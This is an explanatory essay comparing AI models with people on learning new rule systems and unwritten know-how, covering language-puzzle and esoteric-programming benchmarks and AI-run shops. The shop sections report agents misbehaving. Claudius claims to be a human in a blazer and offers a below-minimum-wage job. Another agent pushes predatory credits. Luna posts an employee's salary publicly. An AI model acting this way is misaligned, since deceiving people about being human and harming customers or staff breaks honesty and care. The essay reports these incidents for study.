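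All four sentences also fit a rule in which the verb copies the ending of the word before it. Both rules give the same two answers, so a tester who marks only the translations can't tell which one the learner has found. A fifth sentence would show which rule is correct. If "The dogs sleep" is "mikun vela", the verb doesn't copy the ending of the word before it.

### Translating from one grammar book

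Real languages can serve the same purpose if hardly anyone has written in them online. Machine Translation from One Book, or MTOB, uses Kalamang, a Papuan language spoken in Indonesia. According to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the test to study how models handle long documents, Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web. The model gets a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs, and must translate new sentences. The designers also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for their own trials.

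This task differs from the puzzle because the book states the rules. The hard part is finding the relevant ones among hundreds of pages and using several at once. A fair human comparison would be someone with the same book and enough time to study it.

Someone who knows only the Kalamang words for "dog", "bone" and "eat" can guess the English sentence without knowing any grammar. Translating into Kalamang leaves much less room for guessing, because the endings and word order have to be right. *Cartridges* tests only translation into English, so a good score there is weaker evidence that a model has learned the grammar. The materials are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

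### Disguising the spelling

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students solve puzzles like the one about dogs and birds. The languages are real, so a model may already know some of them. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the spelling of the languages in 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems so that knowing the language would no longer help.

The team wrote a separate set of permitted letter swaps for each problem, because random swaps could ruin the puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A random swap would destroy the connection between the suffix and the vowel before it, so the rules for the Turkish problem let a pair such as e and i trade places with another pair but keep the two letters together. The team also removed the languages' names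 and made up to six disguised versions of each problem.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%. On problems in Japanese and Finnish, the disguise lowered scores by 59 points. The models had evidently been relying on what they already knew. In a separate trial, the team removed the example sentences needed to solve each problem. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. It translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples.

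The disguise might also make the puzzles harder for people, since the words look stranger. To check, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. People scored 5.7% lower with the disguise. On the same six problems, models scored 8.6% lower on average, and reasoning models scored 5.8% lower. So on easy problems, the disguise lowered scores about as much for reasoning models as for people. Some of the larger drop across the whole test may therefore have a cause other than models being unable to use what they already knew about the languages.

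The human trial measures how much the disguise lowers people's scores, but it can't show how a typical person would score on all 82 problems, some of which are hard. For *Think Fast* (2026), four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad estimated how long people need for a problem sheet. Their average estimates ranged from 8 minutes at the easiest level to 75 at the hardest. GPT-5 scored 81% on the easiest disguised problems and 31% on the hardest.

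GPT-5's results also varied between disguised versions of the same question. When the team counted only its worst result on each question, its score fell to 29%. Taking the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score, but a solver who fully understood a problem should rarely get it wrong because the letters changed.

### A gold medal in Bucharest

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger comparison with people. In July 2026, models were given the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. Members of the official jury marked five of the AI entries under the same rules they used for the 255 contestants, without knowing which system had produced which answers.

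Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5 points, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0. Only three contestants did better than Opus. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 60.5 points, enough for silver. Earlier studies had consistently found frontier models weak at such puzzles.

The contestants are a demanding baseline because most had qualified through national competitions and many had practised on old problems. Typical adults would probably do far worse. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn a new rule system from a few dozen examples as well as very able people can, without using images and with little help from memory.

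Nine large models did much better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the languages, each of which has a short article on English Wikipedia, but this knowledge only weakly predicted their success on the problems. Sánchez and colleagues then removed the languages' names and background from the problems. Opus's score on an automatic measure fell from 60.1 to 57.2, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over seven models, the only clear loss was on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. This loss doesn't suggest that the models relied on memory, because solvers needed the name for one of the questions, as a clue that "Dnye" means "language".

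The problems used unfamiliar languages in a familiar format. Decades of past problems are public, and a model may have been trained on them, just as the contestants had practised on them. Some teams entered small models in a parallel contest, and those that trained their models on past puzzles gained nothing from it. This suggests that training on past problems isn't enough to win a medal, though it might help a large model more. Five problems are also too few to show small differences between models.

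The strong results don't extend to weaker models. Sánchez and colleagues combined four mid-sized open models by choosing the best answer to each task after the fact, which no real user could do. Even with this advantage, the combination earned only 20.3 points, and half of the contestants scored higher.

The jurors noticed that contestants tended to find one compact set of rules for a whole problem, while models often explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemini, for example, explained the colour words in Yélî Dnye incorrectly until it reached a question directly about how they were formed, which it answered correctly. The team had asked for a separate explanation with each task, which encourages this kind of inconsistency. The jurors also found that the leading models missed broad patterns that some contestants noticed, and often gave more complicated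 rules than necessary. These problems are harder to attribute to the procedure.

Models and people found many of the same things hard. Across all the points in the marking schemes, the correlation between how hard models and people found each point was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. This is moderate evidence against the idea that models struggle with quite different tasks than people do, though it comes from only five AI entries, three of them weak.

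### Programming in languages hardly anyone uses

Programming languages have an advantage over human languages as tests, because a computer can check the result. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five that people invented as curiosities. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like the script of a play.

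Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. This program multiplies 3 by 2:

`+++[->++<]`

The three plus signs put 3 in the first cell. The part in brackets subtracts 1 from that cell, moves right, adds 2 and moves back, repeating until the first cell reaches zero. The second cell then holds 6. Learning the commands takes a few minutes, but sorting a list with them means keeping track of dozens of cells by hand.

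The test has 80 ordinary programming exercises, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python. In the unusual languages, they solved between 0% and 11% when given the documentation, and only exercises from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points. No model solved any exercise in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

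Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported quite different results. It tested models on four of the five languages and let them edit files, run their programs without limit and submit each answer up to three times.

| Model | Average over four languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
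| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had also taken the original test, so the same model went from near zero to near perfect, including from 0% to 100% on Whitespace. The early scores measured whether it could write a correct program with little or no chance to test it, which few human programmers would attempt. They were therefore little evidence of whether it could learn these languages.

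The best models also avoided writing directly in Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. Instead, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises, down from 79, and Opus solved 27. The models had learned the language in one sense, because writing a program that generates correct Brainfuck requires knowing what each command does. But this method turns much of the work back into Python, which is far better documented. The results are therefore good evidence that the models are resourceful, but weaker evidence that they can think directly in an unfamiliar system.

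In the experiment most relevant to learning from text, researchers gave weaker models a written summary of the successful strategy, and it hardly helped. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck exercises both with and without the summary. It solved 64 when it also got a small library of working Python tools that contained no solutions. Haiku solved only 7 even with the same help. So Sonnet could use a method someone else had built but couldn't build it from a description. Many student programmers have the same trouble, although neither study tested people.

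### Following a rulebook

CL-bench tests learning that is more like what people do at work. Each of its 1,899 tasks comes with new material, such as a fictional country's laws, the rules of an invented game or the manual for an imaginary product. Dou and colleagues found that ten models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

A model fails the whole task if it misses one item on the checklist, so models can get these low scores even if they pass most items. If a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each item, it would pass a task of average length (16.6 items) about 25% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.1's score.

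Hidden requirements in the checklists explain few of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its material. The study also tested twelve existing methods for improving the results, and none helped much.

Scores depended heavily on the kind of rule. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those that used new mathematical systems. Tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working out how a simulated world behaves were harder than those that required applying stated rules, and models solved an average of 11.8% of them. Scores also fell as the material grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest, which fits the view that limited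 working memory holds models back.

These results all come from models about a year old, and there is no human score to compare them with. A person given 60 pages of invented law and a checklist of 17 requirements would also miss some of the requirements.

### Familiar problems under changed rules

A tester can also change one rule of a familiar problem, for example by asking for arithmetic in base nine. The digits then run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 47 and 35, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83.

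Wrong answers to such a problem show which mistake the learner made. A learner who answers 82 has added in base ten, while one who answers 73 has understood the base but forgotten to carry. The same learner should also do the sum in base ten, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the learner's performance depends on habit.

Data on base nine is easy to get, since textbooks explain number bases and a computer can generate endless practice problems. A less common change to arithmetic, such as a rule that carrying adds 2 to the next column instead of 1, would make a better test. Disguised versions of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, similarly rename familiar actions. Some text questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also require a model to go against its habits.

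People also find changed rules hard because old habits are strong, as when they drive abroad on the other side of the road. A drop in a model's score therefore counts against the near-human view only if people's scores drop less.

### Finding a hidden rule

In the tests so far, someone else chose the examples, but scientists have to choose their own. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised an experiment to study how people do this. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt sure of the rule, they announced it.

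Most people first guess that the rule is even numbers rising by two, and test it with something like 8, 10, 12. Wason's actual rule was any three rising numbers. The table shows why such tests don't help.

| Possible rule | 8, 10, 12 | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Any numbers rising by two | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Any rising even numbers | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
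| Any rising numbers | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A learner could try a hundred sets like 8, 10, 12 and be no closer to knowing which of the four rules is right. Trying 3, 5, 7 and then 2, 4, 10 would be enough to identify it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right with their first announcement, though 21 eventually did. Those who more often tried numbers that didn't fit their own guess tended to find the rule sooner.

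Trying examples that fit one's guess is sometimes a sound way to test it, although psychologists call the habit of looking only for support confirmation bias. If the guess is too broad, an example that fits it may well be rejected. Someone who guesses "any rising numbers" when the rule is "rising even numbers" will discover the mistake by trying 3, 5, 7. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which turns Wason's task into a test for language models, draws on later work by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, so it evaluates a model's choices by how its guess relates to the true rule.

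*Failing to Falsify* reports that no model got more than 26% right on an earlier test of this kind, which had only 50 items. That score shouldn't be compared with the 21 out of 29 people who eventually succeeded, because the rules were different. Giving a current model Wason's own rule wouldn't be fair either, because the experiment is in many psychology textbooks and the model could answer from memory. A fair comparison would give models and human volunteers the same new rules.

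Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s, is a richer version. The dealer secretly writes down a rule, such as "after a red card, play an odd number". Players try to get rid of their cards, and the dealer says only whether each card is right. Players receive extra cards for a wrong play, which penalizes careless experiments. In a later version, a player who thinks she knows the rule can start predicting the dealer's verdicts, with a heavy penalty for a mistake. A tester could use this to measure how well a player judges when she has seen enough. Anyone can play by telephone, and the dealer can invent a new rule each time. Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which also require players to experiment, Eleusis doesn't involve spatial reasoning.

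### Predicting a sequence

An even more basic kind of test gives the model a series of symbols and has it predict the next one. SuperARC, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, measures the complexity of each sequence by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. A string such as 01010101 is simple because a short program can print "01" repeatedly, while a long string with no pattern is complex because the program has to contain most of the string. The test is based on the idea that understanding data means compressing it, so a system that finds the short program has understood the sequence.

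*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which presents a competing test from the same tradition, makes two criticisms of SuperARC. The first is that SuperARC uses a fixed stock of sequences, mostly strings of 0s and 1s, and doesn't ensure that each has only one reasonable continuation. For example, if the pattern 0110 repeats, the next digit is 0. But the same string can be built by starting with 0 and repeatedly adding a copy with every digit flipped, which gives 0, 01, 0110 and then 01101001. Under that rule the next digit is 1, so a marker who accepts only one of the two digits would reject a reasonable answer.

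This problem is more serious for short sequences than for long ones, because fewer simple rules fit a longer sequence. A tester could also ask for the rule along with the next digit, and accept any rule that is short enough. Even then, no general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can be sure that a better rule doesn't exist.

The other criticism is that SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses only digits to exclude it. Digits do reduce the help a model gets from its training text, although many well-known sequences appear in reference works. But they also make SuperARC a poor test for comparing models with people, who rarely have to find patterns in strings of 0s and 1s and can't easily remember a long one. A low human score might reflect the format more than the person's ability to find rules. It would therefore be hard to say what a model scoring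 above or below people meant for general intelligence.

### Where can models be compared with people?

Of all these tests, only the olympiad put models and people through the same problems under the same marking.

| Test | Comparison with people | Best model result |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistics olympiad, 2026 | 255 selected students | Fourth place |
| LingOly-TOO | 172 people, on six easy problems | 48%; on the easy problems, the disguise hurt people and reasoning models about equally |
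| EsoLang-Bench | None reported | 11% without full tools, 99.7% with them |
| CL-bench | None reported | 23.7% |
| Wason-style rules | 29 people, on Wason's rule only | 26% on other rules, in an early test |

The best models now match able people on short language puzzles, except for a few of the very best contestants. This supports the view that models are near-human at learning from examples, and it undermines the claim that they can only recombine what they have read. It is weaker evidence about long material, because an olympiad problem fits on a page or two, while CL-bench tasks can run to 65,000 tokens. A comparison with people is most needed on those longer tasks.

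The olympiad also measured success without accounting for how much time or text it took. Contestants had six hours for the five problems, and a model may generate a great deal of text before it answers.

### What goes wrong when models fail?

Models sometimes fail because they find the wrong rule. At the olympiad, Gemini split two verbs from Komnzo, a language of New Guinea, in the wrong place and then invented a sound change to make the pieces fit. Every model also missed a small marker that Komnzo uses for events further in the past. People make mistakes like these too, and the jury's scoring allows for them.

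Perhaps more often, a model has the right rule but misapplies it. In one CL-bench task, a user wants an urgent drone delivery and demands a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the manual and correctly refused to use the command, but its safe alternative left out the required airspace request and didn't specify the drone or its destination. Dou and colleagues found that, for every model, over 60% of failed answers misused the material in some way. Stronger models overlooked less of the material, but they misused it about as often. In its early attempts at Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 similarly usually recognised the method an exercise needed but then lost track of which memory cell it was on.

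It's less clear how often models settle on a rule after too few tests. In one Brainfuck exercise, Opus submitted a handwritten program that failed the hidden checks, then wrote a generator whose output passed. The first submission looks hasty, though trying early may have been sensible with three submissions allowed. Most of Wason's participants were also hasty, so a model that jumps to conclusions would be like people in that respect.

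The invented language offers a simple way to measure this. After the first four sentences, the tester tells the learner that "vela" means "sleeps" and asks for a translation of "The dogs sleep". Both "mikun vela" and "mikun velan" fit the evidence so far, and a careful learner would say that before choosing one.

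## Can models do work whose know-how was never written down?

Unlike a linguistics olympiad problem, most jobs don't come with all the information needed to do them. A new shop assistant learns from colleagues which customers want help and which want to be left alone, but she might struggle to put the difference into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on through practice and correction, little of which is written down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

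Models have had mixed results in work whose know-how was never written down. They ran vending machines badly at first and later fairly well, but a full-sized shop under an AI manager was still losing money in September 2026. They did much worse than experts on business decisions, though the test favoured the experts. A newer model beat the best human attempts at choosing AI research experiments.

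### Why some skills leave no record

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unwritten. People could write down the first kind but never have, because they keep it secret or think it too obvious to mention. The second is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which few riders can explain. The third, such as knowing how to ride safely through a particular city's traffic, depends on customs that people absorb by living there.

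Some of this knowledge depends on eyesight, as when a baker judges a crust, but much of it doesn't. A manager can tell over the phone that an excuse is unconvincing, a shopkeeper can bargain with wholesalers by email, and a research supervisor can choose the next experiment from a page of results.

Most jobs require both written and unwritten knowledge. Thousands of books explain profit margins and employment law, but none record what the residents of one particular street will buy. If a shop fails because its manager sells goods below cost, the manager has failed at the written part of the job, so missing data is a poor explanation for the failure.

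### A fridge in an office

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to manage. The model, nicknamed Claudius, controlled pricing, stock, customer service and negotiations with suppliers, according to VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?* It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over the messaging service Slack. It was told to make a profit and to avoid letting its balance fall below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

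Claudius lost money, selling goods below cost and handing out discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's account of the second phase, reports that employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

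Other agents did no better that summer. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered customers credits that were effectively a loan on terrible terms. It focused more on the "trust" and "business" scores that a customer had asked it to include in every message.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, without training either model to run a shop. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up past customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

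Since the model and its tools changed together, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from a better model. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius tended to promise low prices and quick delivery as soon as a customer asked for something. Anthropic then told it to research both before answering, which made its quoted prices higher and delivery times longer, but more realistic.

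A human shopkeeper would probably adopt that habit after a few bad orders. Here, people noticed the mistake and wrote the rule, so they did much of the learning from experience. The episode shows that a model can follow a shopkeeper's habits once somebody has put them into words, but not that it can learn them on the job.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Unlike an apprentice, Claudius had no teacher who knew more than it did.

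Some failures continued. Both agents were ready to agree months ahead on a price for January's onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the system, and they got it to give away the machine's entire stock.

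Few shopkeepers serve customers who compete to trick them, so these incidents exaggerate how badly the model would do in an ordinary office. But Claudius was weak at judging people and had trouble telling a joke or a scheme from a sincere request. Those conversations were in writing, so poor vision doesn't explain this weakness.

### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for frontier models by the time it opened its first full-sized shop, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on Union Street in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit.

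Luna had far more control than Claudius. It handled the shop's banking, email, accounts, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 job interviews. Andon Labs remained the legal employer, guaranteed the workers' pay and kept the power to intervene.

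Accounts of the shop's losses conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a *New York Times* report, reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. But LobsterBlog reports a remaining balance of $61,186 after five months, and etailment also puts it at a little over $60,000. The $62,000 was therefore probably what Luna had left, and the balance had fallen by about $39,000.

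The shop took in about $20,000 over those five months. Andon Labs paid Anthropic roughly the same amount to use Claude, and the rent came to $37,500. Nobody could have made a profit there with sales that low, but the founders chose the premises, and a human manager might have turned down the lease.

Luna did choose the stock, so the poor selection is harder to excuse. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a *New York Times* reporter found empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though it normally sells for $25. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, although the street gets plenty of foot traffic.

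Thirteen days after the opening, Luna had warned in a post called *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality would have to bring them back. Luna could give this standard retail advice, yet it filled the shop with things few people wanted. Andon's co-founder Axel Backlund has suggested that the model can do each task separately but may lack a strategic element.

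The closest thing in this experiment to knowledge that nobody had recorded is knowing what would sell on Union Street. A shop owner usually learns this by watching from the counter what people pick up and put back. Luna had cameras, but it mostly dealt with customers when they paid, speaking to them through a telephone receiver. The poor stock may therefore reflect a lack of access to that knowledge as well as poor judgment.

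### Forgetting, not seeing and not minding

Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs had to prompt it to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. LobsterBlog, citing *TIME*, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and proposed dismissal only after a manager at Andon made clear that they wanted the worker dismissed. If so, the dismissal is weak evidence of Luna's own judgment.

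A manager that forgets its own rules has a memory problem, which better software might solve. The table sorts some mistakes that had other causes, along with one by Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) collects Mona's troubles.

| What happened | What the agent probably lacked |
|---|---|
| Luna lost track of its attendance policy | Memory |
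| Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster | Sight |
| Luna heard "Olipop", a brand of soda, as "lollipop" | Hearing |
| Claudius had to ask a person to make each purchase | Authority |
| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Information about the kitchen, or the sense to ask |
| Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Judgment |
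| Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel | Judgment |
| Luna approved time off that left nobody to open the shop | Judgment, or willingness to refuse |

A lenient model may know how to be strict and still not do it. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training models to be helpful, which made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon's other founder, Lukas Petersson, has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

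Petersson also thinks a human boss would have dismissed the late employee much sooner, and News Anyway calls the delay a problem of passivity. Waiting to be asked does no harm in a card game, but much of a shopkeeper's work is noticing what needs doing without being asked.

Nearly all the mistakes of judgment in the table concern things that people have written about at length. Management guides explain why salaries are confidential, and cookbooks explain what canned tomatoes are for. Because the relevant knowledge was available, these failures count against the near-human view but are little evidence of how models handle knowledge that was never written down.

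The staff had some of that knowledge. Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, although he also called Luna a decent manager. His colleague Kaia Rivera told the *Times* that she had to "boss the boss". The shop's results reflect the staff's competence as well as Luna's.

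Neither Project Vend nor Andon Market had a person run the same shop for comparison. New shops often lose money, so the losses alone can't show that Luna did worse than a human beginner would have. A fair experiment would need several similar shops with the same budget, some run by human managers who could use only email, telephone and cameras.

Trading is easier to repeat than shopkeeping. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran four independent versions of a market in which Claude agents bargained over employees' belongings on Slack, with no human help after the start. The same design could include human bargainers.

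Andon's experience suggests that messier businesses are harder to run. Vending machines have gone best, while the shop and the café are harder (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A vending machine has a short list of products and no employees who might be late.

### Questions from executives' own experience

A model's advice is easier to test than its actions because giving advice doesn't require hands, a bank account or staff. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each question describes a situation in about 200 words. In one, the head of a German grocery chain must decide whether to open 300 stores in northern Italy, convert stores there with a local partner, or invest at home and run a small trial in Italy.

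The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Two experts marked every answer without knowing who or what had written it. They scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, checked it against the list and ranked the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if its quality score averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist.

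For 33 questions, the author wrote an ideal answer, which other experts marked alongside the models' answers.

| Answers by | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, the 33 questions | Quality, the 33 questions | Checklist met, the 33 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question authors | Not tested | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
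| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |

The experts solved 92.4% of the questions and Fable solved 39.4% of the same ones, a gap of 53 points. Fable's better-known score of 56.9% is not for the same set of questions. But the experts had also written the checklists used to grade the answers, which gave them an advantage. On general quality, where the checklist mattered less, they led Fable by only 0.29 points out of 5, so most of the gap in solved questions comes from the checklist.

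The grocery question asks for a one-page memo that recommends one option, but its checklist also includes a comparison of labour costs with and without Italy, a breakdown of investment by component, and a discussion of the political risk from job cuts. One model recommended investing at home and supported this with reasons and figures, but met no more than two of the eight items. Another grocery executive who hadn't seen the checklist might also have missed several. The markers ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, compared with 9% for Fable, but they had just used the same checklist.

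The way the team selected questions also lowered the models' scores. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met no more than 60% of the items on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. An answer needs 60% to pass, so the test began with questions that one model tended to fail. No such step removed questions that people found hard.

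Expert markers often disagreed. One marker gave the grocery memo an average of 4.2 for quality and the other gave it 1.8. Across the test, the correlation between two markers' preference rankings was 0.34. If there are no ties, this means they agreed on which of two answers was better about two-thirds of the time. These disagreements average out over 413 questions, and harsh and lenient markers produced much the same order of models. But averaging wouldn't remove a preference that most of the markers shared, such as one for answers that resemble their own.

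Perhaps half of this know-how was really unwritten, though that is a guess. Much has been written about the local matters that the questions deliberately involve, such as works councils, the employee bodies that German firms must consult. But people learn which objection a particular kind of board will raise first mostly by attending its meetings. The models also had no tools and couldn't ask questions, which is the first thing most advisers would do. EuroExec is good evidence that the leading models of mid-2026 left out points that practitioners consider essential, but it is much weaker evidence of how far models trail experts. Newer models have also come out since.

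### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Students usually learn it by working for years beside someone who has it. Published papers are a poor substitute because they report what worked and leave out most of the failed attempts.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill mattered less than the choice of what to try. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Roughly speaking, an investigation that took the best expert 100 hours of computing would have taken the model about 43.

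Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, models ten months earlier were less than a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts, and a test last winter would have supported the opposite conclusion.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that a model can match people at something they learn mainly through experience. The human baseline was demanding, and no one wrote their own answer key. But AI research is one of the better-documented crafts, with vast amounts of public code and discussion, and it is the craft Anthropic's staff know best. The result doesn't show that Opus would have good judgment in a different field, such as archaeology.

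Feedback may explain part of the contrast with EuroExec. Like a researcher, the model could see the result of a bad experiment and change course, whereas EuroExec allowed one reply with no correction. The models and human baselines also differed, so the two results conflict less sharply than their headlines suggest.

Feedback may matter even more during training, because reinforcement learning lets a model practise and be corrected without anyone writing the skill down. A developer can automatically score thousands of short computing experiments, but it can't open thousands of shops on Union Street and wait five months for each one's accounts. If this explanation is right, models should do well at unwritten skills that are quick and easy to practise and score, and badly at those whose results take months to arrive. Simulated shops would help only as far as simulated customers behave like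 real ones. Developers can also pay experts to write down their know-how, which then no longer counts as unrecorded.

### Teaching hands by voice

Manual skills are the clearest case of knowledge that people rarely write down. A model without hands can still be tested on them by coaching a learner. The learner does the work and describes what she sees and feels, while the model asks questions and gives instructions by voice or text.

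BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a study of office workers in which an AI manager got employees to plan their day in advance 44% of the time and log in on time 42% of the time, compared with 45% and 44% for a human manager. Reminding people to plan their day takes little unwritten skill, and with only 27 people in three groups, even a fairly large difference between the managers could have gone unnoticed.

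A test of handwork would need a skill that no one has recorded, which rules out knitting, bread-making and bicycle repair because they have many guides. Suppose a small factory has an old knitting machine that drops stitches in damp weather, and only its operator knows how to prevent it. She spends an hour on the phone explaining how to a model, and another hour explaining it to a person who has never used the machine. The model and the person then each coach ten beginners by voice.

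If both groups keep dropping stitches, the operator probably couldn't put what she knows into words, and the failure isn't evidence against the model. If only the human coach's beginners succeed, the explanation may have been enough for someone who has worked with her hands all her life, but not for a model that never has. The tester can check this by giving the model a transcript of the successful coaching and having it coach ten new beginners. If they still drop stitches, the model has trouble teaching the skill even when it has the words that worked.

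## Do models need far more data than people to learn the same thing?

Developers can pay experts to write down what they know, and critics of the near-human view think this explains most of what models can do. They argue that a model is competent only where its developer has supplied a lot of data, while a person can become competent from very little. If they are right, a model's good exam score mainly shows that someone collected relevant training data.

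The strongest general argument against the near-human view is that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. This is true of training, in which a model takes in at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. The argument is weaker for models that have finished training, which can now learn some new games and languages from about as little material as people need. The hardest question for both sides is whether a model can keep what it learns and build on it.

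### How developers supply a skill

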